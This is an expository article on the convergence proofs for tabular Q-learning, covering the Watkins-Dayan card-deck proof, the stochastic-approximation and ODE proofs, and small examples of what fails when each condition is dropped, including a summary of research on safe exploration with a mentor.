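# Convergence Proofs for Q-learning: What They Guarantee and What They Do Not

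## Q-learning and what it means for it to converge

Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The program, or agent, keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation, and it adjusts one of those numbers after every step. Christopher Watkins introduced the method in a 1989 Cambridge doctoral thesis. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that, under stated conditions, the numbers converge to the correct ones with probability 1.

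### States, actions and rewards

The theorem applies to a finite Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a world with finitely many states and actions. At each time step the agent observes the current state s and takes an action a. It then receives a reward, a number whose average r(s, a) depends only on s and a, and the world moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities don't change over time or depend on anything that happened before the current step. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat this independence from the past as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

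One of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) recharge. Searching on a low battery sometimes drains it completely, and the robot then has to be rescued and loses 3 points. If the chance of a flat battery also depended on the battery's age, "low" would no longer describe the state fully enough, and the two-state model would not be an MDP.

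A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly with some randomness. To compare policies one needs a single score for a long stream of rewards, and the usual score is the discounted sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step late and for about 0.35 if it comes ten steps late. A reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10. That quantity is also known as the effective horizon, since it gives a rough idea of how many future steps matter.

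### The table the agent is after

The correct value for a state-action pair, written Q*(s, a), is the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. An agent with the whole Q* table would need no further planning, because it could take the action with the highest value in each state, which is called acting greedily. An MDP can have several optimal policies, but Watkins and Dayan point out that its Q* values are unique.

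What singles it out is an equation. The Bellman optimality operator, here in the notation of Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, takes any table Q and produces a new one:

(BQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the maximum over all actions a′ available in s′. The new entry is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states. Q* is the only table that the operator leaves unchanged.

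Sutton and Barto illustrate the equation with a five-by-five grid and γ = 0.9. Every action in one special cell earns a reward of 10 and moves the agent to a cell whose optimal value is 16.0. By the equation, the special cell's optimal value is 10 + 0.9 × 16.0 = 24.4, which matches the value they list.

The operator is also a contraction. If two tables differ by at most some amount in every entry, then after one application they differ by at most γ times that amount. Any starting table therefore converges to Q* when the operator is applied repeatedly. With γ = 0.9, it takes 44 applications to bring the largest error below one per cent of its initial value. However, each application uses the transition probabilities, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment does not have.

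### The update rule

Q-learning gets by without them. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′, it changes the entry for (s, a) as follows:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

Here α is the step size, or learning rate, which sets the weight of the newest observation. Suppose the old value is 2, α is 0.5, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the best action in the next state currently has the value 4. The newest observation gives a target of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The new value is half of 2 plus half of 4.6, which is 3.3. Every other entry in the table stays the same.

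Regehr and Ayoub (2021) remark in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* that this rule contains no transition probabilities. The operator averages over all the states the agent might reach, whereas the update uses only the state it did reach, so a single update can move the value the wrong way. If the agent returns to the same pair and earns 1 again, but this time lands in a state whose best action has the value 0, the update's target is 1 and the entry drops from 3.3 to 2.15. With the step size fixed at 0.5, the entry would keep fluctuating like this forever. The averaging has to come from many visits and from step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, which the theorem specifies.

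The 4 in the worked example is itself an estimate, taken from the same table the agent is still learning. Early in training most of these estimates are poor, so the agent is often correcting one poor estimate using another. It is not obvious that this process converges at all, let alone to Q*.

### How the agent chooses actions while it learns

The behaviour policy, not the update rule, chooses the next action. Always taking the action with the highest current value can fail badly. For example, a world might have one state and two buttons, where the left button always gives a reward of 1, the right button always gives 2, γ is 0.9 and both entries start at 0. If the agent presses left first, that entry rises above 0 and the greedy choice is left from then on. The entry for left climbs towards 10 and the entry for right stays at 0, but the correct values are 19 for left and 20 for right.

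The common remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration. With a small probability ε, often 0.1, the agent picks an action at random; otherwise it picks the one that currently looks best. In the two-button world, the agent would eventually press right, and would keep pressing it often enough to learn its value.

Those random actions do not change what the table estimates, because the update always uses the best next action, whatever the agent does next. Q-learning is called off-policy because it learns about the optimal policy from actions that another policy chose. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the value of the action the agent takes next. In the example above, if that action were a random one with the value 0, Sarsa would move the entry from 2 to 1.5, while Q-learning moves it to 3.3.

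Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning with Sarsa on a grid with a cliff along one side. Each step gives a reward of −1, falling off gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start, and both agents explore with ε = 0.1. Q-learning finds the values of the optimal path, which runs right along the edge, and its random moves occasionally take it off the cliff. Sarsa's estimates account for the random moves, so it learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. Q-learning's table describes optimal behaviour better, but the agent does not follow the optimal policy while it explores.

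### Convergence with probability 1

Chance enters Q-learning through the world, which may respond differently to the same action, and usually through the behaviour policy as well. Two runs of the same program will produce two different sequences of tables. Convergence with probability 1 is a statement about the whole collection of possible runs:

Pr( the largest error |Qₜ(s, a) − Q*(s, a)| in the table tends to 0 as t → ∞ ) = 1

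Some runs may fail to converge, but together they have probability zero. Similarly, a fair coin tossed forever could in principle land heads every time, but the share of heads tends to one half with probability 1, because the sequences in which it fails to do so have a combined probability of zero.

Convergence with probability 1 means that, for any margin of error, the table eventually stays within that margin of the correct values on almost every run. This is stronger than convergence in probability, which only requires the chance of a large error at step t to shrink to zero as t grows. Suppose an estimate is badly wrong at step t with probability 1/t, independently of all other steps. At any late step the estimate is almost certainly fine, so it converges in probability. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so on almost every run the estimate is badly wrong infinitely often,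 and it does not converge with probability 1.

The definition of convergence does not limit how many steps Q-learning takes before its error stays below a given level, and that number varies from run to run. A claim that the error is below 0.1 with 99 per cent probability after a million steps is a finite-time bound, which needs a separate proof.

A policy that has stopped changing does not prove convergence either. The greedy agent with the two buttons settles on left after its first press and keeps choosing it forever, even though it is the worse button and both entries are wrong. A policy can also be optimal before the estimates are accurate. Greedy choices depend only on which entry in a row is highest, so estimates of 11 and 12 for the two buttons would already produce the right behaviour, although both are 8 points too low. If every entry is within ε of its true value (ε here is an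 error, not an exploration rate), and the best action in each state beats the others by more than 2ε, the greedy policy is already optimal. Where the gaps are smaller, Belomestny and colleagues give a bound of 2ε/(1−γ) on the discounted reward lost by acting greedily. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 in the table can reduce the discounted reward by up to 2 points.

People who train agents mostly watch the curve of reward per episode instead, and take it as a good sign when the curve goes flat. But a flat curve can mean several things, and it can make the learned policy look worse than it is. Sutton and Barto trained a Sarsa agent to cross a windy grid on which the shortest route takes 15 steps. Its greedy policy became optimal, but its average trip stayed at about 17 steps because the agent was still making random moves one time in ten.

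In another of their examples, the curve levels out even though the agent still makes an avoidable mistake too often. The agent can stop at once for a reward of 0, or move to a second state where each of many actions ends the episode with a noisy reward that averages −0.1. Moving on is always a mistake. But the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so Q-learning overestimates the value of the second state, and the agent at first strongly prefers it. With a fixed step size of 0.1, this preference never quite goes away. Even after the curve has levelled out, the agent moves on about 5 percentage points more often than its random exploration requires.

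Learning that is merely slow can also look like a plateau. In *Turing Award 2025*, a web page of recollections, Watkins shows a half-finished run on a 500-by-500 grid, with ε = 0.1 and starting values below the true ones. A map of the agent's visits shows what Watkins calls "path habits", inferior routes that the agent keeps using long after it has learned to reach the target.

### Where the method came from

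Watkins had tried without success to formalise Piaget's theories of how intelligence develops in children, and had taken a job at Philips Research Labs. In 1987 the company sent him to a machine learning workshop in California, where Richard Sutton gave him a 1983 paper on an algorithm that learned to balance a pole. The algorithm worked, but Watkins could see no theory behind it. He found one in the Philips library, in a 1962 book on dynamic programming, the family of methods that solve an MDP by applying Bellman's equations. Those methods assumed the whole MDP was known in advance. Watkins asked what an animal could do if it lived inside an MDP and had to discover it one step at a time.

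Watkins's thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), was officially about animals. Behavioural ecologists already used dynamic programming to calculate how an animal should behave. Watkins thought it implausible that animals do such calculations, and looked for ways to reorganise the calculations so that an animal could learn the values of its actions directly, with no model of its surroundings and only a short memory.

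The abstract of Watkins's thesis says that it proves Q-learning works, but his *PhD Thesis* web page describes only a sketch of a proof. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, told Watkins that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, which led to the 1992 paper. *The Challenge of Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, 1992), the introduction to the journal issue containing that paper, called the proof "a landmark result" and described Q-learning as the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithm at the time.

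Watkins and Dayan closed their paper by noting that such a convergence guarantee had "previously eluded most methods of reinforcement learning". Sutton and Barto attribute the early proof to Q-learning's off-policy update. The update targets Q* regardless of how the agent behaves, so a proof does not have to track a behaviour policy that changes with the table. In Sarsa, the behaviour policy and the table depend on each other. A convergence proof for Sarsa came only in 2000, and it requires the agent's exploration to fade in the limit.

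## The convergence theorem and how it is proved

Watkins and Dayan's theorem covers Q-learning with a table of values and a discount factor below 1. It has four conditions:

- The MDP has finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is larger in size than some fixed number R.
- Every step size is at least 0 and less than 1.
- For each state-action pair, the step sizes at the agent's visits to that pair add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

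If these conditions hold, then with probability 1 every entry Qₙ(s, a) tends to Q*(s, a) as the number of steps n goes to infinity.

The condition on the two sums carries the names of Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, who published the first theory of this kind of averaging in 1951. If α₁, α₂, α₃, … are the step sizes at the first, second, third and later visits to one pair, the Robbins–Monro conditions are

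α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞  and  α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both conditions, because their sum grows without limit and their squares add up to about 0.645. With these step sizes, each entry is the plain average of its starting value and all the targets the agent has seen for that state-action pair.

The infinite sum requires exploration, although the list does not include it. Every step size is below 1, so finitely many cannot add up to infinity, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan call this the most important condition of the theorem. They concede that it may look strong, but argue that no method could guarantee finding an optimal policy under a weaker one. The visits can come in any order and need not form a continuous path, so a simulator could start each step in any state.

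### The deck of cards

The 1992 proof relies on an artificial decision process, the action-replay process, which Watkins and Dayan describe as a card game. Each learning step adds a card to the top of a pile, recording the state, action, reward, next state and step size. The bottom card, number 0, holds all the initial Q-values.

A position in the game consists of a state s and a level n, where level n means that cards 0 to n are still in play. To take action a, the player searches down the pile for a card for s and a, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the step size on that card. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and moves to its next state, and the game continues with only the cards below that one. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting value for s and a, and the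 game ends.

The two updates worked through earlier, which started from an entry of 2, make a small deck. Both cards show a reward of 1 and a step size of 0.5. The older card leads to a state worth 4 and the newer card to a state worth 0. A player who takes action a in state s with both cards in play has three possible results:

- heads on the newer card (probability 1/2), worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1
- tails, then heads on the older card (probability 1/4), worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6
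- tails twice (probability 1/4), worth the starting value of 2

The average is 0.5 + 1.15 + 0.5 = 2.15, which is the value that Q-learning had in its table after the second update.

Lemma A of the proof is that this always happens: the table after n steps contains exactly the optimal action values of the game at level n. Watkins and Dayan prove it by induction on the number of cards. At level 0 only the bottom card is left, so the starting values are the only values possible. Suppose the lemma holds for n − 1 cards, and add a card for the pair (s, a) with step size α, reward r and next state s′. For every other pair the new card makes no difference to the game, and Q-learning leaves those entries alone too. For (s, a), the coin lands tails with probability 1 − α, and the player is then in the same position as with n − 1 cards, which is worth the old entry. It lands heads with probability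 α, and the player collects r and continues from s′ with n − 1 cards. The optimal value is therefore

(1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

and this is the update rule.

The induction needs step sizes between 0 and 1, so that they can serve as probabilities, and a separate table entry for each state-action pair. It doesn't need the Robbins–Monro conditions or any assumption about how the world produced the cards, so Lemma A would hold even if the experience in the deck were invented. Any error in the table therefore comes from a difference between the game and the real MDP, and the rest of the proof shows that this difference disappears as the deck grows.

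### From the game to the real process

One difference between the game and the real process is that the game always ends, since each action uses up at least one card. Discounting makes this harmless, because whatever happens after the first k actions is worth at most γᵏR/(1−γ), which tends to 0 as k grows. The game therefore only needs to resemble the real process over some finite number of actions.

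Those actions have to stay high in the deck, because near the bottom there are only a few cards for each pair and the game may look nothing like the real process. A player starting at level n falls below some lower level l only if the coin lands tails on every card for the chosen pair in between. The probability of this is the product of the factors (1 − α) for those cards, and that product is at most

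exp(−(the sum of their step sizes))

For each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity, so the probability tends to 0 if l stays fixed while the deck grows. With step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, all the cards for a pair are equally likely to be replayed. If a pair has 1,000 cards, the chance of ending up on one of the ten oldest or on the bottom card is 11 in 1,001. Applying the argument to each of the k actions shows that all of them stay above level l with high probability.

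High in the deck, the game's transition probabilities are close to the real ones. Let X be the probability that taking action a in state s leads to a particular next state s′ in the game. Each new card for (s, a) changes it as follows:

new X = (1 − α) × old X + α × (1 if the card shows s′, otherwise 0)

In the real process those ones and zeros have mean P(s′ | s, a), so X → P(s′ | s, a) with probability 1 by a standard theorem about averages of this form, which requires both Robbins–Monro conditions. The game's average rewards converge in the same way, provided the rewards are also bounded. This is the only step of the proof that involves the randomness of the real process. Q-learning might fail only on runs where one of these averages does not converge, and together those runs have probability zero.

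To bring the error below some ε, Watkins and Dayan first choose a number of actions k large enough that later rewards hardly count. They then choose a level l above which the game's rewards and transition probabilities are accurate enough. Finally, they choose a height h from which k actions rarely lead below l. The neglected rewards, the falls below l and the remaining inaccuracies each contribute at most ε/3 to the error. Once the deck has more than h cards, every entry of the table is within ε of its correct value.

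The constants are not meant for practical use. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the proof uses a horizon of 61 actions and requires the game's transition probabilities to be accurate to about 0.000009. It shows that a suitable h exists on almost every run but gives no way to calculate it.

Watkins and Dayan's proof is loose in two places. It compares the two processes over a fixed list of actions, although an optimal policy chooses each action based on the state reached. Its bound on the effect of inaccurate probabilities also omits a factor for the number of states. Neither slip threatens the result. Regehr and Ayoub avoid both by using the Bellman operator to compare the game with the real MDP one step at a time. They show that the current error is at most γ times the largest error since some earlier time, plus terms that vanish as the deck grows. They then apply this bound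 repeatedly until the remaining error is small.

The cards also show how Q-learning relates to methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan with the estimates. Q-learning uses each card once, but Watkins and Dayan note that an agent with a memory could put used cards back lower in the deck and learn from them again. If it did this forever, it would find the optimal actions for the sample of experience it had collected, which may differ from the optimal actions in the real MDP.

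They also sketch two extensions. An agent may update several entries at each step, since this only means that several actions are available at the same level of the game. The discount factor may also equal 1 if every course of action is certain to reach a goal state where the process stops. For example, suppose the agent has at least a one-in-five chance of finishing within the next ten steps from any state, whatever it does, and rewards are at most 1 in size. The expected total reward then cannot exceed 10/0.2 = 50, so the certainty of stopping limits the values much as discounting did. However, the proof did not extend easily to updates that use the rewards of several steps at once.

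### Why the Bellman operator is a contraction

Two proofs of a different kind followed soon afterwards. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, objected that the 1992 proof depends on a construction peculiar to Q-learning and so hides the method's connection with stochastic approximation, the general theory of solving equations from noisy measurements. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, called the card argument "very clever" but found that it ran into difficulties when some assumptions were relaxed. Both new proofs start from the fact that the Bellman optimality operator B is a contraction.

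The derivation takes a few lines. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be any two tables, and let d be the largest difference between corresponding entries:

d = max |Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a)|

Apply B to both tables and compare the results for one pair (s, a). The immediate reward is the same in both and cancels, which leaves

|(BQ₁)(s, a) − (BQ₂)(s, a)| = γ |Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (max Q₁(s′, a′) − max Q₂(s′, a′))|

In any next state s′, the two maxima differ by at most d. The action that is best according to Q₁ has a value in Q₂ that is at most d lower, so the maximum in Q₂ is at most d below the maximum in Q₁, and the same holds with the tables swapped. The sum is therefore a weighted average of numbers no larger than d in size, and the right-hand side is at most γd. This holds for every pair, so the largest difference between BQ₁ and BQ₂ is at most γd.

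B therefore cannot have two different fixed points. If it did, and d were the largest difference between them, applying B would leave both unchanged, so d would be at most γd. Since γ is less than 1, d must be 0, which means the two points are the same.

The result depends on measuring distance by the largest error. Suppose four states have one action each, and every action leads to the first state. The table is wrong by 1 for the first state and correct for the other three. After one application of B with γ = 0.9, all four entries are wrong by 0.9. The largest error has fallen from 1 to 0.9, but the Euclidean distance to the correct table has risen from 1 to 1.8. Many classical proofs in stochastic approximation show that a smooth measure of distance, such as the Euclidean one, shrinks on average. As Tsitsiklis explains, these proofs do not apply easily to Q-learning, so both groups had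 to extend the theory first.

### Separating the noise

The target in the update rule, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), has the average value (BQ)(s, a). Each target is therefore

target = (BQ)(s, a) + w

where w is noise. In the example with two next states worth 4 and 0, suppose that each has probability one half. The average target is then 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the observed target of 4.6 contains noise of +1.8 and the observed target of 1 contains noise of −1.8. For fixed rewards, Belomestny and colleagues write the noise as γ times the gap between the value of the state the agent reached and the average value of the states it might have reached.

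The noise has mean zero, conditional on everything that happened before the agent acted. The proof uses the Markov property to establish this.

Now subtract Q*(s, a) from both sides of the update rule. Since BQ* = Q*, the result is

new error = (1 − α) × old error + α × [(BQ)(s, a) − (BQ*)(s, a)] + α × w

By the contraction property, the term in square brackets is at most γ times the largest error in the table. So the update pulls the entry towards a range narrower than the current largest error, and the noise then shifts it up or down.

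To deal with the noise, Tsitsiklis keeps a separate account of it for each pair. The account N starts at 0 and changes with each visit:

new N = (1 − α) × old N + α × w

With step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, N after n visits is the sum of n noise terms divided by n + 1. It tends to 0 for the same reason that the average winnings from many fair bets do. Other step sizes work if they meet the Robbins–Monro conditions. The infinite sum of the step sizes makes old noise fade, and the finite sum of their squares limits how much noise later updates can add.

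### How the error bound shrinks

The proof needs an initial bound on the error, however large. If rewards are at most R in absolute value and the starting values lie between −R/(1−γ) and R/(1−γ), then no target can exceed R + γR/(1−γ) = R/(1−γ) in absolute value. The entries therefore stay in that range, and no error can exceed 2R/(1−γ). With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 20.

From here the proof goes in phases. Suppose that after a certain time no error in the table is ever larger than D. The proof waits until the noise is small compared with D and will stay small, and then resets the accounts N to 0. From that moment the size of each error is at most Y + |N|, where Y starts at D and follows a rule without noise:

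new Y = (1 − α) × old Y + α × γD

Y falls towards γD. The remaining gap is (1−γ)D times the product of the factors (1 − α), and this product tends to 0 because the step sizes sum to infinity.

A convenient target for the end of the phase is halfway between D and γD:

next D = (1 − (1−γ)/2) × D

To reach the new bound, Y has to come within (1−γ)D/4 of γD, and the noise account has to stay below the same amount. Both eventually happen for every pair. Since there are finitely many pairs, all of them are below the new bound from some time on, and the next phase can begin. Tsitsiklis allows any fixed factor strictly between γ and 1 in place of the halfway value.

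With γ = 0.9, the factor is 0.95. The bound falls from 20 to 19, then to 18.05, and after 90 phases it is just under 0.2, a hundredth of its initial value. Applying the exact operator needed only 44 rounds for the same reduction. The bound takes longer to shrink here because the factor allows for noise and for entries that have not fully adjusted. With γ = 0.99, a hundredfold reduction takes 919 phases.

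The proof sets no limit on the length of a phase. A phase ends when the agent has visited every state-action pair often enough and the noise has settled. How soon the visits happen depends on the behaviour policy, and how soon the noise settles depends partly on chance. Each phase is finite with probability 1, so the error goes to 0.

Jaakkola and colleagues use the same separation into a contracting part and noise with mean zero, but they state the result as a general theorem. It covers any random process that repeatedly averages a list of errors with a new random quantity F. The errors tend to 0 if the list is finite, the step sizes meet the Robbins–Monro conditions, the average of F is smaller than the largest error by a fixed factor, and the variance of F does not grow too quickly with the errors. To prove that Q-learning converges, they check that it meets these conditions. They do the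 same for TD(λ), a method that predicts the future rewards of a fixed policy and spreads each correction over recently visited states. The version of TD(λ) that updates at every step had no convergence proof before.

They also treat boundedness differently. They imagine scaling the whole process down whenever it exceeds a set limit, and prove that the scaled process converges to 0. The scaled process therefore eventually stays under the limit and needs scaling only finitely often, so the original process must converge too.

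### What the later proofs added

Tsitsiklis pointed out that the 1992 proof implicitly treats the step sizes, including which pair is updated at each time, as fixed in advance, although the theorem's conditions do not state this restriction. Read strictly, the proof does not cover the usual epsilon-greedy agent, whose choices depend on what it has learned so far. Tsitsiklis's own proof requires only that the pair and step size be chosen before the outcome is known, because the noise then still averages zero. Regehr and Ayoub later stated the card-deck proof for random paths through the MDP, which also allows the agent's actions to depend on its experience.

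The 1994 proof also allows updates to use outdated information. On a parallel computer, one processor might update the entry for (s, a) using a copy of the entries for s′ made before another processor changed them. Convergence still holds as long as every old copy eventually goes out of use. The phase argument covers this with a small addition, a wait at the start of each phase until all the copies in use date from after the current bound took effect.

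Rewards no longer need a fixed limit either. Finite variance is enough, so a reward can include normally distributed measurement error. The simple calculation of a first bound then fails, because an extreme reward can push an entry outside any range. Tsitsiklis proves separately that the table stays bounded with probability 1.

The largest extension concerns problems without discounting. If every policy is certain to reach a goal state, as Watkins and Dayan had assumed, the Bellman operator is still a contraction when the errors of different entries are weighted suitably. Many ordinary problems violate this assumption. For example, a driver looking for the shortest route through a road network could follow a policy of circling the same block forever. When γ = 1 and such policies are available, the operator may not be a contraction under any measure of distance.

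For these problems, Tsitsiklis uses the operator's order-preserving property. If every entry in one table is at least as high as the matching entry in another, this remains true after the operator is applied to both. The proof then bounds the learner's table between an upper and a lower table that both converge to Q*. It assumes that at least one policy is certain to reach the goal, and that any policy that might never reach it has an infinite expected cost from some starting state. The learner's table must also stay bounded, which holds, for example, when costs and starting values are never negative, as in the driver example.

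### Where each condition enters

The two kinds of proof use the same facts about the MDP and the step sizes, but in different places.

| Condition | Card-deck proof | Stochastic approximation proof |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many state-action pairs | A single height of the deck is enough for all pairs | There is a time by which all pairs have finished the phase |
| Transition probabilities depend only on the current pair | The averages on the cards tend to the real probabilities | The noise has mean zero, whatever happened before |
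| Bounded rewards | Rewards beyond the first k actions have a limited value, and average rewards settle | The errors have a first bound, though finite variance is enough |
| Discount factor below 1 | Distant rewards hardly count | Each phase reduces the bound |
| Step sizes add up to infinity | The player rarely falls to the oldest cards | Old errors and old noise fade |
| Squares of step sizes have a finite sum | The averages on the cards settle | The accumulated noise tends to 0 |
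| A separate entry for each pair | A new card changes the value of one pair only | Updating one pair leaves the errors of the others alone |

The discount factor's role is the easiest to compare between the two proofs. In the card-deck proof it sets how far ahead the two processes have to agree, and in the phase argument it sets how much each phase reduces the error bound. As γ approaches 1, the processes have to agree further ahead and each phase reduces the bound by less, in line with the effective horizon 1/(1−γ).

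### The differential-equation method

A third way of proving convergence treats the table as a point moving through space. While the step sizes are large its path is jagged, but as they shrink the path comes closer and closer to a smooth curve. For Q-learning the curve follows the differential equation

dQ/dt = BQ − Q

where the table is at rest only when BQ = Q, which means at Q*. If there is one state with one action, a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the equation is dQ/dt = 1 − 0.1Q, and its solutions approach the correct value of 10 from any starting point.

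Earlier users of this method generally needed a separate argument to show that the table stays bounded. Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, showed this using a second, simpler differential equation, which leaves out the rewards because they hardly matter when the table's entries are very large. If the solutions of this equation converge to zero, the learner's table stays bounded.

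When the agent updates one entry at a time, Borkar and Meyn's theorem requires each state-action pair's share of the updates to stay above some fixed positive level in the long run, which is a stronger condition than infinitely many visits. Tsitsiklis had avoided the differential-equation method because of a similar requirement, that visits to the pairs have well-defined average frequencies. But the method applies to a wide range of problems. Borkar and Meyn used it to give the first convergence proof for a form of Q-learning that updates entries one at a time and optimises the average cost per step instead of a discounted sum.

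*The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2025) extends Borkar and Meyn's boundedness result to noise that follows a Markov chain, so successive noise terms can be related. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives a different convergence proof for Q-learning, based on a theorem of Robbins and Siegmund and written in a form that the proof assistant Lean 4 can check.

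## The conditions of the theorem, tested one by one

The proofs use each condition, and a small example is usually enough to show what happens without it. The table may keep changing, but in several of the examples below it settles on the wrong values.

### Endless visits

The agent has to visit every state-action pair infinitely often. If it stops visiting a pair after a thousand visits, the pair's entry keeps whatever error it had, and the error spreads to the entries for states that lead there.

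In an infinite world, an agent can fail to meet this requirement by drifting. For example, if an agent in an endless row of rooms moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, then with probability 1 it enters each room only finitely often. Such drift is impossible in a finite world, but a finite world can contain a trap, a state from which the agent cannot return.

Suppose a robot in a workshop can either work, which earns 1, or jump off a ledge, which earns 0 and breaks it permanently, so it earns nothing more. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are 10 for working and 0 for jumping. An epsilon-greedy robot with ε = 0.1 whose estimate is already higher for working still jumps with probability 0.05 at every step. Its chance of lasting 100 steps is about 0.6 per cent, and after it jumps, the Q-table entry for working never changes again.

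Exploring less does not remove the difficulty. If the probability of a jump at the nth step is 1/(2n), the robot still eventually jumps with probability 1, because these probabilities add up to infinity. If the probability is 1/(2n²), the robot has a 36 per cent chance of never jumping, but on those runs it learns nothing about jumping.

A reset does help, because the visits need not form a continuous path. Someone can carry the robot back to the workshop after every fall, just as a video game restarts when the player loses. Without resets, researchers usually assume that traps don't exist. For example, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues assume in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (2000) that every state can be reached from every other.

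Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this assumption "may have led us entirely astray" in the search for safe ways to explore. They study a much more ambitious kind of learner than Q-learning. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that follows computable probabilities, its expected discounted reward approaches the best available from its current position. These environments never restart, and what happens next may depend on the whole past. They prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or become incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to destroy itself.

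The proof starts from an agent that has tried some plan n times in a recurring situation and will never try it again. One computable environment matches the real one so far, but in it one more attempt would bring the maximum reward for ever. The agent's behaviour there would stay far from optimal, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt at one of those plans has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ, which tends to 0.

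The theorem assumes that no agent can earn nearly the maximum reward forever in the real environment, since an agent that had found a way to do so could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the known asymptotically optimal agents explore so much that the result holds for them even without this assumption. The argument depends more heavily on the range of environments that the agent must treat as possible. If a designer could rule out in advance that the ledge leads to paradise, the agent would have no reason to keep testing it. The theorem also does not apply to an epsilon-greedy Q-learner, because that kind of exploration is too simple to be optimal in every computable environment. The workshop robot still faces the same conflict, because the convergence theorem for Q-learning requires it to keep jumping.

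The definition is also odd because it compares the agent with the best anyone could do from its current position, so a broken robot that can no longer earn any reward counts as optimal.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot if the task is flying. The agent hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. They prove that in the limit it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. Its safety depends on the mentor, who must be trustworthy but need not be an expert.

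Another response is to give up asymptotic optimality. In *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai asked why the lesson was not to prefer Bayesian optimality, in which an agent weighs the expected gain from exploring against the risk. The reply was that the mentored agent can itself be Bayesian, and that the mentor is there to help it. The paper describes a Bayesian agent that may stop exploring for good, and calls this reasonable. Such an agent may never discover a better action, so it is not guaranteed to find the optimal policy.

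### Learning the best route while falling off

Even if resets make every mistake reversible, exploration still lowers the agent's reward. In Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking task, the best route takes 13 steps, and on 11 of them one of the four possible moves leads over the edge. With ε = 0.1, the agent makes that move with probability 0.025 each time. About one attempt in four therefore ends in a fall, even when every entry in the table is correct.

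Singh and colleagues give an example with three states and no randomness in the environment, in which exploration changes which action is best. With γ = 0.9, the better action in one of the states is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. If half of the agent's actions are exploratory, these values become 58.6 and 58.8, which reverses their order. A random move after the first action can reduce the agent's reward, and the second action avoids that risk. Q-learning converges to 75.8 and 74.9 in both cases.

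A common compromise is to let exploration fade without ending. Singh and colleagues show that ε = c/n works, where n is the number of visits to the current state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The exploration probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent tries every action infinitely often in every state it keeps returning to. They also tend to 0, so its behaviour becomes greedy in the limit. On the cliff, falls would become rarer but never stop. Fading exploration also makes the agent adapt more and more slowly if the world changes.

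A system can still succeed when the condition is ignored. Singh and colleagues list several successful systems that no convergence theorem covered. These systems always took the action that currently looked best, and they include a world-class backgammon program and programs for controlling elevators and scheduling space shuttle work.

### One schedule or a counter for each pair

Since the Robbins–Monro conditions apply to each pair's own visits, a sequence of step sizes can meet them as a whole but not for every pair. For example, suppose the step size at time t is 1/t, whichever pair the agent visits, and the agent visits one particular pair only at times 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The visits never end, but the step sizes at those visits add up to only 1. The weight left on the starting value is

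(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.289

A starting value of 100 would therefore contribute about 29 points to the entry for ever.

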